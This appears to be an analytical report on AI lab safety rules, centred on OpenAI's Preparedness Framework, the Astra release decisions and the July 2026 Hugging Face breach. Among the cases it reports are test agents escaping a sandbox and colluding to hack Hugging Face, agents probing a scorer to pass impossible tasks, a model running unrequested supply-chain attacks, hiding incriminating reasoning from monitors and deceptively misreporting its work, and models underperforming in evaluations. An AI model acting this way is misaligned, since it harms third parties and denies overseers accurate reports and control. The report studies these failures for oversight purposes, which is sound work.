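# Whether release gates, pay schemes and other lab rules make AI researchers act safely

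## How lab rules are meant to change what researchers do

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, write rules for their own researchers. They cover who may approve a new model, what staff earn for finishing it, how employees can object, and which outsiders may inspect the work. Most of the rules are voluntary, though California, New York and the European Union have begun to turn some into law. They supplement technical safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, by addressing a different weak point, the people who decide what to train, how hard to test it and when to stop. Hospitals, space agencies and banks have used similar rules for decades, with mixed results.

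### Safe conduct over the life of a model

Safe research conduct is what staff do to keep research from causing harm. They run the required tests, stay within agreed limits, report anomalies and stop when told. Their specific duties depend on how far along the model is in development.

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term about that loosely, but California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data, then refine it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. Careful researchers check what a training task actually rewards before the run starts,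 and halt the run if they find in the logs that the model is earning its reward by some trick.

The next step is evaluation, the systematic testing of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. When the skill being tested is dangerous, such as hacking, staff run the test in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach on the internet or on the company's own machines. Safe conduct here is mostly dull but important work. Staff need to confirm that the sandbox is closed, keep failed tests in the record, and test again after a change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

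Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Some of these systems are agents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as systems that plan and act on their own towards a complex goal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) singles out several internal jobs, including AI research, generating training data and evaluating models. A fault in any of these can carry over into the next model. A safe researcher gives an agent only the permissions its task needs, reads its logs,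 and reports anything it does that nobody asked for.

When a developer releases a model, it gives outside users access and usually publishes a system card, which describes how the model was trained and tested and its known limits. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then the developer has already chosen which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A rule that applies only at release comes after those choices and may not change them.

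### Four kinds of rule

The best-known lab rules are in frontier safety frameworks, published documents in which a developer links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first pilot followed that September. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. A typical clause requires the developer to add safeguards or hold a model back if the model reaches a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon.

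A release gate requires named people to review evidence and approve a model before it goes to users. A stage gate is the same kind of check placed earlier, before training continues or before staff start using the model. The evidence may be a safety case, a structured argument that the activity is acceptably safe. A gate is meant to give the decision right, the authority to approve, delay or stop, to someone other than the person who gains by going ahead. Someone who has spent a year on a model, and whose standing depends on it, is badly placed to judge whether one more odd test result matters.

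Release gates vary a good deal in how far they move the decision away from the researchers. In NVIDIA's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a model with the second-highest risk score needs the approval of a business unit leader, and only a model with the highest score goes to an independent committee. A business unit leader presumably also gains when the unit ships, in which case the first of those gates passes the decision to someone more senior who still has an interest in approving it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want decisions to be challenged before they are made, by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on approval.

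Incentive schemes leave decisions to researchers but change the rewards by making pay, promotion or equity depend on measured results. Imagine a researcher who finds a strange result a week before launch and needs two weeks to investigate it. If her bonus depends on the launch date, investigating costs her money; if it depends on finishing the required tests, investigating may earn her some. Vesting, the schedule on which an employee comes to own promised shares, extends the incentive over years, and a clawback lets the company take back an award if a problem surfaces later. The weakness of these schemes is that people can improve the measured result without acting more safely. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients, and a lab team could similarly keep its incident count low by classifying incidents as minor.

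Reporting rules reduce the personal risk of objecting. Someone who objects to an anomaly tends to face the consequences alone (a delayed project, an annoyed manager, perhaps a lost job), while the benefit goes to strangers. The rules therefore ban retaliation, provide anonymous channels and, in some factories, give workers the right to halt the work. Any worker on a Toyota line can pull a cord that stops production, and nobody may punish them for it.

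*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any existing law. An employee who reports the breach therefore can't be sure that statutes protecting reports of illegal acts cover her. SB 53, which California enacted a few months later, closes part of that gap. Under the text archived by AGORA, a large developer must comply with its own published framework or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It must also give "covered employees" an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on their report, and it may not retaliate against them for disclosing a catastrophic danger. But a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and sees something alarming in the logs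 may well fall outside that definition. If so, she would still have whatever protection California's general whistleblower statute gives people who report violations of law, but not SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

Outside checks make researchers who break safety rules more likely to be caught. The checks may be done by an auditor, a government institute, or an embedded assessor, who works inside the lab with access to some internal material. A team that expects an outsider to rerun its tests has less reason to skip them, though the effect depends on what the outsider can see and what happens after a bad finding. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that independent evaluators can currently look and warn but cannot stop anything. Outsiders also still rarely assess whether developers keep to their own frameworks. Bengio and colleagues say this is because most frameworks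 are new, little information is public, and there are no standard audits.

### Who joins and who stays

All four kinds of rule can change how a given researcher behaves. They can also change which researchers work at a lab, and the two effects are hard to tell apart from outside the lab.

Suppose a lab has a hundred researchers, forty of whom report anomalies promptly. Management starts rewarding prompt reports, and two years later fifty-five researchers make them. If the lab still has the same hundred people, at least fifteen of them have changed their behavior. But if thirty left and were replaced, the entire gain could come from hiring. Distinguishing changed behavior from hiring would require records that track individuals from before the rewards began.

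A change in researchers' behaviour may fade once the reward stops, while a change in who works at the lab takes longer to happen and longer to undo. A change in staff also contributes to what researchers on workplace accidents call safety climate, the staff's shared view of how much managers value safety when it competes with speed or output. Selection can also move caution between labs without increasing it across the industry, as when a careful researcher leaves one lab for a rival.

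People with similar worries can make opposite choices. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing there, stayed, although he thinks it more than ten per cent likely that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't tie either choice to a particular rule, but pay, exit terms and the treatment of objectors seem like the kind of things that could influence such a choice.

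### Coverage, detection and action

A gate stops a piece of unsafe work only if three things happen in order. The work has to pass through the gate (coverage), the review has to reveal the problem (detection), and the decision maker has to act on it (action). That gives

share of unsafe work stopped = coverage × detection × action

with each factor conditional on the one before. Detection counts only unsafe work that reached the gate, and action counts only problems that the review revealed. On those definitions the multiplication is exact, and it needs no assumption that the factors are independent.

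Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lab starts 100 unsafe projects. Ninety reach review, reviewers spot the problem in 63 of those, and the decision maker stops about 50 (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50). Each step works most of the time, but about half the unsafe projects still go ahead. Ten never reach review, reviewers miss the problem in 27, and the decision maker allows about 13 even though reviewers found the problem.

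| Invented gate | Coverage | Detection | Action | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Perfect detection | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Little passes through it | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Little passes through it, all else perfect | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Perfect detection, rarely acted on | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Since no factor can exceed 1, the product can never exceed the smallest of the three. Improving one factor raises the product by the size of the improvement times the other two factors. At the first gate in the table, each extra point of detection raises the share stopped by 0.72 of a point. With coverage at 0.05, it raises the share by only 0.04 of a point, so a lab could spend heavily on better evaluations there and barely increase the share stopped.

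Coverage is probably the biggest concern for research before release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The law also requires a developer's framework to address the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that it doesn't define that word. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models deployed externally and, only "in some cases", to those deployed internally. Kwon and Casper add that staff can retrain and rewire an internal system continuously, with no release dates to separate versions, so a review may cover a system that no longer exists a month later.

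Detection is difficult because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability during an evaluation, Bengio and colleagues report. Action is also difficult because decision makers know that delaying a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

The formula leaves out deterrence, since researchers who expect a gate to refuse an unsafe project may never start it. It also leaves out false alarms, so a gate that refuses everything scores a perfect 1. Raising one factor can lower another, for instance when a stricter review tempts people to route work around it. Adding a second gate helps if its failures are independent of the first one's. Two independent gates at 0.50 would together stop 75 per cent, but two gates that rely on the same evaluation will tend to miss the same projects.

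The other kinds of rule act partly through these same factors. Good reporting channels and outside checks make problems more likely to be detected, and pay affects what the person in charge does about them, since that person has a bonus too. Case histories rarely allow precise estimates of these factors, but they can usually show whether the risky activity went through the gate, whether anyone saw the problem, and what the person in charge then did.

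### What experts recommended in 2023

Many of these practices had expert backing before the first framework appeared. In April and May 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked 92 specialists from labs, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of the 51 who replied. On average, 85.2 per cent of them agreed with each statement. Agreement reached 98 per cent for risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on use, and red teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses). Lab employees agreed more than academics did.

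Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording pushed the figures up. It is easy to favour audits when the statement doesn't specify what the auditor may see or who has to act on the findings. They also chose the sample partly from experts they already knew. I think the lower end of the ranking would be more informative than the top if the sample were larger. For example, the proposal to treat internal deployments like external ones came 45th of 50, with a mean of 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2. No statement dealt with how labs pay their staff, and whistleblower protection came up only when respondents suggested additions.

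The survey recorded what experts thought labs should do, but their agreement is not evidence that the practices work. Nearly three years later, Bengio and colleagues still described the evidence on real-world effectiveness as limited, and cited a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

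## OpenAI's release gate, from its first rules to the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI calls its frontier safety framework the Preparedness Framework. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates the first version to 18 December 2023. That version also set up a Safety Advisory Group. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed on 15 April 2025. It dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in running the process. The biggest decisions under the framework so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then, later that month, withheld its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

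### From evaluation to recommendation

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A deployment has to go through the process if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't already address. This includes every frontier model meant for outside users, as well as agents that only staff will use if they substantially advance what AI systems can do. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the rules apply.

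Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can, for example, automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

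OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if the company never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

Staff begin with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff test a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

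The advisory group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It considers the scores but isn't bound by them. The group may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which can involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. Together the two reports serve roughly as a safety case. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

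### Who can overrule whom

The group only advises. The chief executive or someone he designates, whom the framework calls OpenAI Leadership, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the group's advice, accept a risk that the group thought too high, or decide without the group. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

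Leadership also appoints the members of its advisory group to one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member who argues against a launch may therefore depend for reappointment on the person who wanted it. This falls short of the independent challenge that Rosenbacke and colleagues asked for. The board is more independent, but it can reverse a decision in time only if it learns of the problem before the release.

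Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and may report a suspected breach of the rules. An employee could in principle find out that leadership had overruled its advisers, but could not block the release.

Leadership can release a model against the group's advice, and it can also hold back a model the group has cleared. A withheld model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the group objected.

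### When a rival releases first

If another company releases a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon and puts no serious safeguards on it, anyone who wants that help can get it there. OpenAI's safeguards then prevent less harm than before, but they still cost money and annoy legitimate users.

Under the framework, if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that capability. To do so, OpenAI must assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". It must also share information to support that last claim.

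Public acknowledgement is the firmest of the three, since outsiders can easily tell whether it has happened. The other two leave OpenAI a lot of discretion, because it makes the risk assessment itself, and a company's safeguards can be weak and still be more protective than those of a rival that has almost none. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would set the minimum standard for the rest.

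Rivals can also affect a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have already released past the threshold. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that this consideration decided the outcome, though it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. In the Astra case, OpenAI justified the release by the model's own safeguards and didn't cite the clause in its announcements.

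### Shorter tests in 2025

Shortly before the second version of the framework came out, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that, according to people familiar with the company's testing, staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. GPT-4, released in 2023, had gone through about six months of tests. Some testers of o3, the model OpenAI was then preparing, had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers did not find some of its dangerous capabilities until two months into testing.

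OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It made a similar case in its new framework a few days later, arguing that more frequent releases call for tests that can keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" to check that the quick tests measure the right thing.

Both accounts could be true. Automation shortens tests that already exist, but it helps much less with the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described, where people spend weeks with a model and find something nobody had thought to test for. The complaints came from unnamed people and the reply came from a company defending its launch schedule, so neither is independent evidence about whether the shorter tests missed anything. But the change made the release gate rely more on automated proxy tests to detect dangerous abilities.

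### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments.

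The company immediately tightened sandboxing and network limits, strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the files someone would need to steal to copy it), and began monitoring every agentic use of Astra, including in training and evaluation. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for this monitoring at roughly 20 per cent. The affected Astra work was still on hold on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

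Detection and action both worked fairly well. Evaluators found a dangerous capability before release, and managers slowed the work within a day of concluding that it might be Critical.

OpenAI's response was still milder than the most literal reading of its rules. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and the detailed security controls in its appendix are for High models. OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. It could argue that "cannot rule out" is not a finding that the model is Critical, and that the controls of 7 August may count as the missing standard. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, partly because another of its unreleased models had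 broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI formally designated the model as the first to meet the Critical threshold and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September but initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

The framework lets OpenAI's leadership release a model at any danger level once it accepts that the safeguards are good enough, which is why a model could receive the highest rating and go on sale two days later. OpenAI says the gate delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks and changed the protections around the model. OpenAI itself produced most of the evidence that those protections were sufficient.

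### Two tests, opposite results

A model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous if it does so without being asked. Part of OpenAI's case for releasing Astra was therefore that it stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most striking evidence came from a "honeypot" test, which places a tempting target within the model's reach and records whether the model goes after it. In OpenAI's version, built from the hardest tasks in a cyber evaluation, Sol tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused an action, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's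 coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported the opposite ranking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that in simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which target software that other programs rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol.

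| | OpenAI's honeypot test | UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated cyber evaluation with very hard tasks | Simulated software projects, some outside the model's task |
| Safeguards | Off, or observing without blocking | OpenAI's cyber classifiers off |
| Counted as a failure | An attempt on the off-limits target | A completed attack that nobody had requested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
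| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The institute's test and OpenAI's honeypot test both ran without working cyber safeguards, so a difference in safeguards can't explain the reversal. Both sets of figures concern what the model does when nothing stops it, and they don't estimate how often a customer would see such behaviour in the released product.

OpenAI counted attempted attacks, while the institute counted completed ones, which take skill as well as willingness. If both models started an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded one time in six and Astra three times in four, their completion rates would be about 7 and 30 per cent. Those rates are close to the institute's figures, even though neither model would be more willing than the other. But skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, quotes the institute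 as finding that Astra engaged in "a range of unsanctioned attack activities" at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI's training is another possible explanation. The company focused on making Astra respect security restrictions and stay within scope, and it modelled the honeypot on the misconduct in the July breach. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misconduct without becoming more restrained in situations that look different. A score of zero also doesn't mean that the behaviour never happens. After 100 clean runs, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 per cent.

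Models can also notice that they are being tested. According to Jackson, the institute found that Astra often appeared to be aware that it was in a simulation, which might make its attacks less worrying. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, replied that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had stated were real. Test awareness could also have affected OpenAI's result, since a model may leave a honeypot alone because it recognises it as one.

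OpenAI disclosed a separate weakness in the Codex comparison. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If the flags came partly from monitors that read this reasoning, they could have fallen partly because the monitors missed more misbehaviour. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring.

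Both results could be correct under the conditions each team tested. Together, though, they don't support OpenAI's general claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. A fair comparison would run both models in both environments, with the same safeguards off, and count attempts separately from completed attacks.

The institute published 25 days after the rollout began. Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether a deployment warrants outside testing and arranges it "when available and feasible". In August it said it would work with government agencies to test Astra. If the institute shared its results before 3 September, the review had revealed the problem and leadership judged it tolerable. If the results came later, leadership approved the release without the most unfavourable evidence. More outside testing would help only in the second case, because it can detect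 a problem but can't make leadership act on it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to admit assessors to its labs in November, and they too would help only with detection.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was to appear in ChatGPT and Codex and handle longer tasks with less supervision.

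CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. She said the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal report did not name.

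Mint reports that the model had improved in another respect, "model laziness", which is the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. This improvement may well be connected to the failure, because a model that gives up less easily is also more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain speaking of a trade-off.

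On one reading, the gate constrained OpenAI, since safety staff found a specific shortfall and the company gave up a launch it wanted. The timing was bad for OpenAI because its annual developer conference opened the next day. Jackson notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and that investors had been reacting badly to news of safety problems. The written rules also partly support this reading. For a High or Critical model, the framework requires a report on the safeguards against the model itself causing harm. In that report, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably follows instructions, and the framework lists lying to the user as evidence against that claim.

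On the other reading, leadership held the model back because the public was watching. OpenAI had spent the summer disclosing incidents in which its models went beyond their limits, and had just paused some training because of another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed. California's attorney general had opened an investigation that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. It would have been awkward to release a model that was worse than its predecessor at staying within its limits.

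Withholding Astra may also have set OpenAI back less than the headlines implied. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two models to the GPT-6 line the week before and had others on the way. OpenAI also plans to build later versions on the same base model, so it can still use the underlying work.

The test results are probably genuine. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the decision to withhold the model as a publicity stunt, but that seems unlikely given how investors reacted, and a company looking for an excuse could have found a more flattering one than a deceptive model. It is much less clear that any rule required OpenAI to act on the results. The framework sets no pass mark for deception or for staying within scope, and neither CNA nor Mint mentions a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Jain said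 the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the bar could be a written score, a comparison with the previous model, or her team's judgement.

If the standard is that a new model should be no worse than the last, GPT-6 Astra met it on OpenAI's tests but would have failed it on the UK institute's. Under that standard, whoever chooses the tests has a large say in which models pass the gate.

The two readings could also both be true. Public pressure could have worked through the gate by making leadership more willing to take advice it would have rejected a year earlier. In that case, the chance of action rose while coverage and detection stayed the same, and that chance may fall again when public attention moves elsewhere.

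The most useful evidence on whether the gate was binding or OpenAI used its discretion would be the required scores and the date OpenAI set them. If OpenAI set them before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and the model missed them, the gate looks binding. If it chose the standard only after seeing the results, the decision looks more like discretion.

The advisory group's recommendation would also help decide between the two readings. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports the group receives and the reasons for its decisions, so there should be a record if the group reviewed the model. If the group cleared the model and leadership withheld it anyway, that would be strong evidence for the second reading. Advice against release would be weaker evidence for the first, because leadership can ignore advice. It would be stronger if launch preparations continued until the advice arrived and stopped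 right afterwards.

Pressure would be the better explanation for what changed if OpenAI had released a model with a similar shortfall before July, when fewer people were looking, or if it later released a successor with equally poor scores once scrutiny had eased. If it held back another model for the same reasons when scrutiny was low, despite having much to lose, that would be good evidence that the gate can constrain the company.

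Some of these records may come out in court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Most of the case concerns work that never reached the release gate, and it is not about GPT-6.1 Astra. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments.

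## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the rules for research before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Because there was no release for leadership to approve or block at the release gate, the safety of the test depended on OpenAI's rules for research and on what staff did when the test started to go wrong.

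Most of the public information about the staff comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

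They examined what the agents did. OpenAI's own investigation and planned changes were outside their scope, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say that, apart from cuts they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The account of what the agents did therefore has some independent support, but the account of what staff knew and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

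### A hacking test with safeguards off

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model, which was about the same size. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and work with other agents, and only a few staff used it. Wijk and colleagues report that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working alone found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

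OpenAI wanted to know the most that the models could do, so it ran the agents without several protections that it builds into its products. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. The agents also lacked "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, and the products' standing instructions to stay within bounds.

That is a good reason to switch off the classifiers, which would have blocked the test, but a weaker reason to leave out the other two protections. A model can attack the target that staff gave it and still follow an instruction to leave other people's systems alone. After the breach, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than one per cent of its earlier level.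 Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI doesn't say whether either protection would have lowered scores on the intended tasks. If the effect was small, leaving them out removed a lot of protection and made the test only slightly more accurate.

Without those protections, safety depended on the sandbox and on someone noticing if it failed. OpenAI already had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it used them mainly on its staff's coding agents rather than on research.

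The test also had a defect that made misconduct more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the answers. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks with no honest solution. Either way, screening out the impossible tasks would probably have helped, though Wijk and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

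OpenAI's report does not say who approved this set-up, or whether anyone outside the team that ran the test had to.

### Three warnings before the breach

Staff saw signs of trouble three times before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The dates and events below come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
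| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking test, where agents were communicating through an internal service | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | Staff took it offline and repaired it, and cyber tests restarted on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unusual account activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

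Detection worked on 27 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the right test and saw that agents were talking to each other. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff then advised against stopping. One likely reason is that signs of hacking can look normal during a hacking test.

News of the responders' discovery also doesn't seem to have spread far. Eight days later, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, the leaders of incident response did not realize that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Staff fixed the flaws they knew about, and the tests restarted. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

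The repairs blocked the route the agents had used but didn't address their tendency to look for a way out, which had appeared in training runs as early as May. If OpenAI had required an explanation for the escape attempts before restarting the tests, the pause might have lasted longer.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That defence is partly convincing for May and June, because security staff at a large company see many alerts and the report doesn't give the number of harmless ones they were handling. It is much less convincing for 5 July, because by then staff knew that test agents had taken control of a system outside their task, and the tests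 were running again two days later.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July with an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI that was not part of the attack. While following up the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the breach. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible.

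OpenAI told Hugging Face what it had found on the day it found it, 20 July, and told the public on 21 July. The agents had made their first outside connection after the restart nearly two weeks before OpenAI found out. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, but they then found another version, and containment was not complete until they stopped it on 29 July.

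### Which duties applied during research

The Preparedness Framework ties OpenAI's main duties to release and extends them to development only for a Critical model. But staff have to run tests like ExploitGym, with at least some safeguards off, to find out what a model can do and whether it is Critical. The duties may therefore not cover development until staff have finished the kind of test that went wrong in July.

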